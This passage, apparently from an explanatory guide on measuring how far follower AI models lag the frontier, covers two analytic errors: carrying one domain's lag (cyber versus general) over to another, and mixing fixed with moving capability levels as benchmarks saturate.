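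- **One domain's lag is applied to another.** The lag appears without the name of the test, or an estimate of cyber risk uses a general index. No fixed correction will repair this. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good overall as a model from the previous December but as good at cyber tasks as one from February. Its cyber lag was thus about two months shorter than its general lag, whereas in Epoch AI's figures the cyber lag is the longer one.

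- **Fixed and moving levels are mixed.** "Advanced AI" means last year's capability in one paragraph and this year's frontier in the next, often in a claim that AI is spreading and concentrating at once. Ask what would happen if the frontier stopped moving for a year. Followers would close a gap measured from the frontier, but the number of actors above a fixed level would keep growing. A chart that uses the same benchmarks for many years can hide this error, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call that approach a mistake because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once most models score near the maximum on an old test, open and closed models look equal however far apart they are on harder work.
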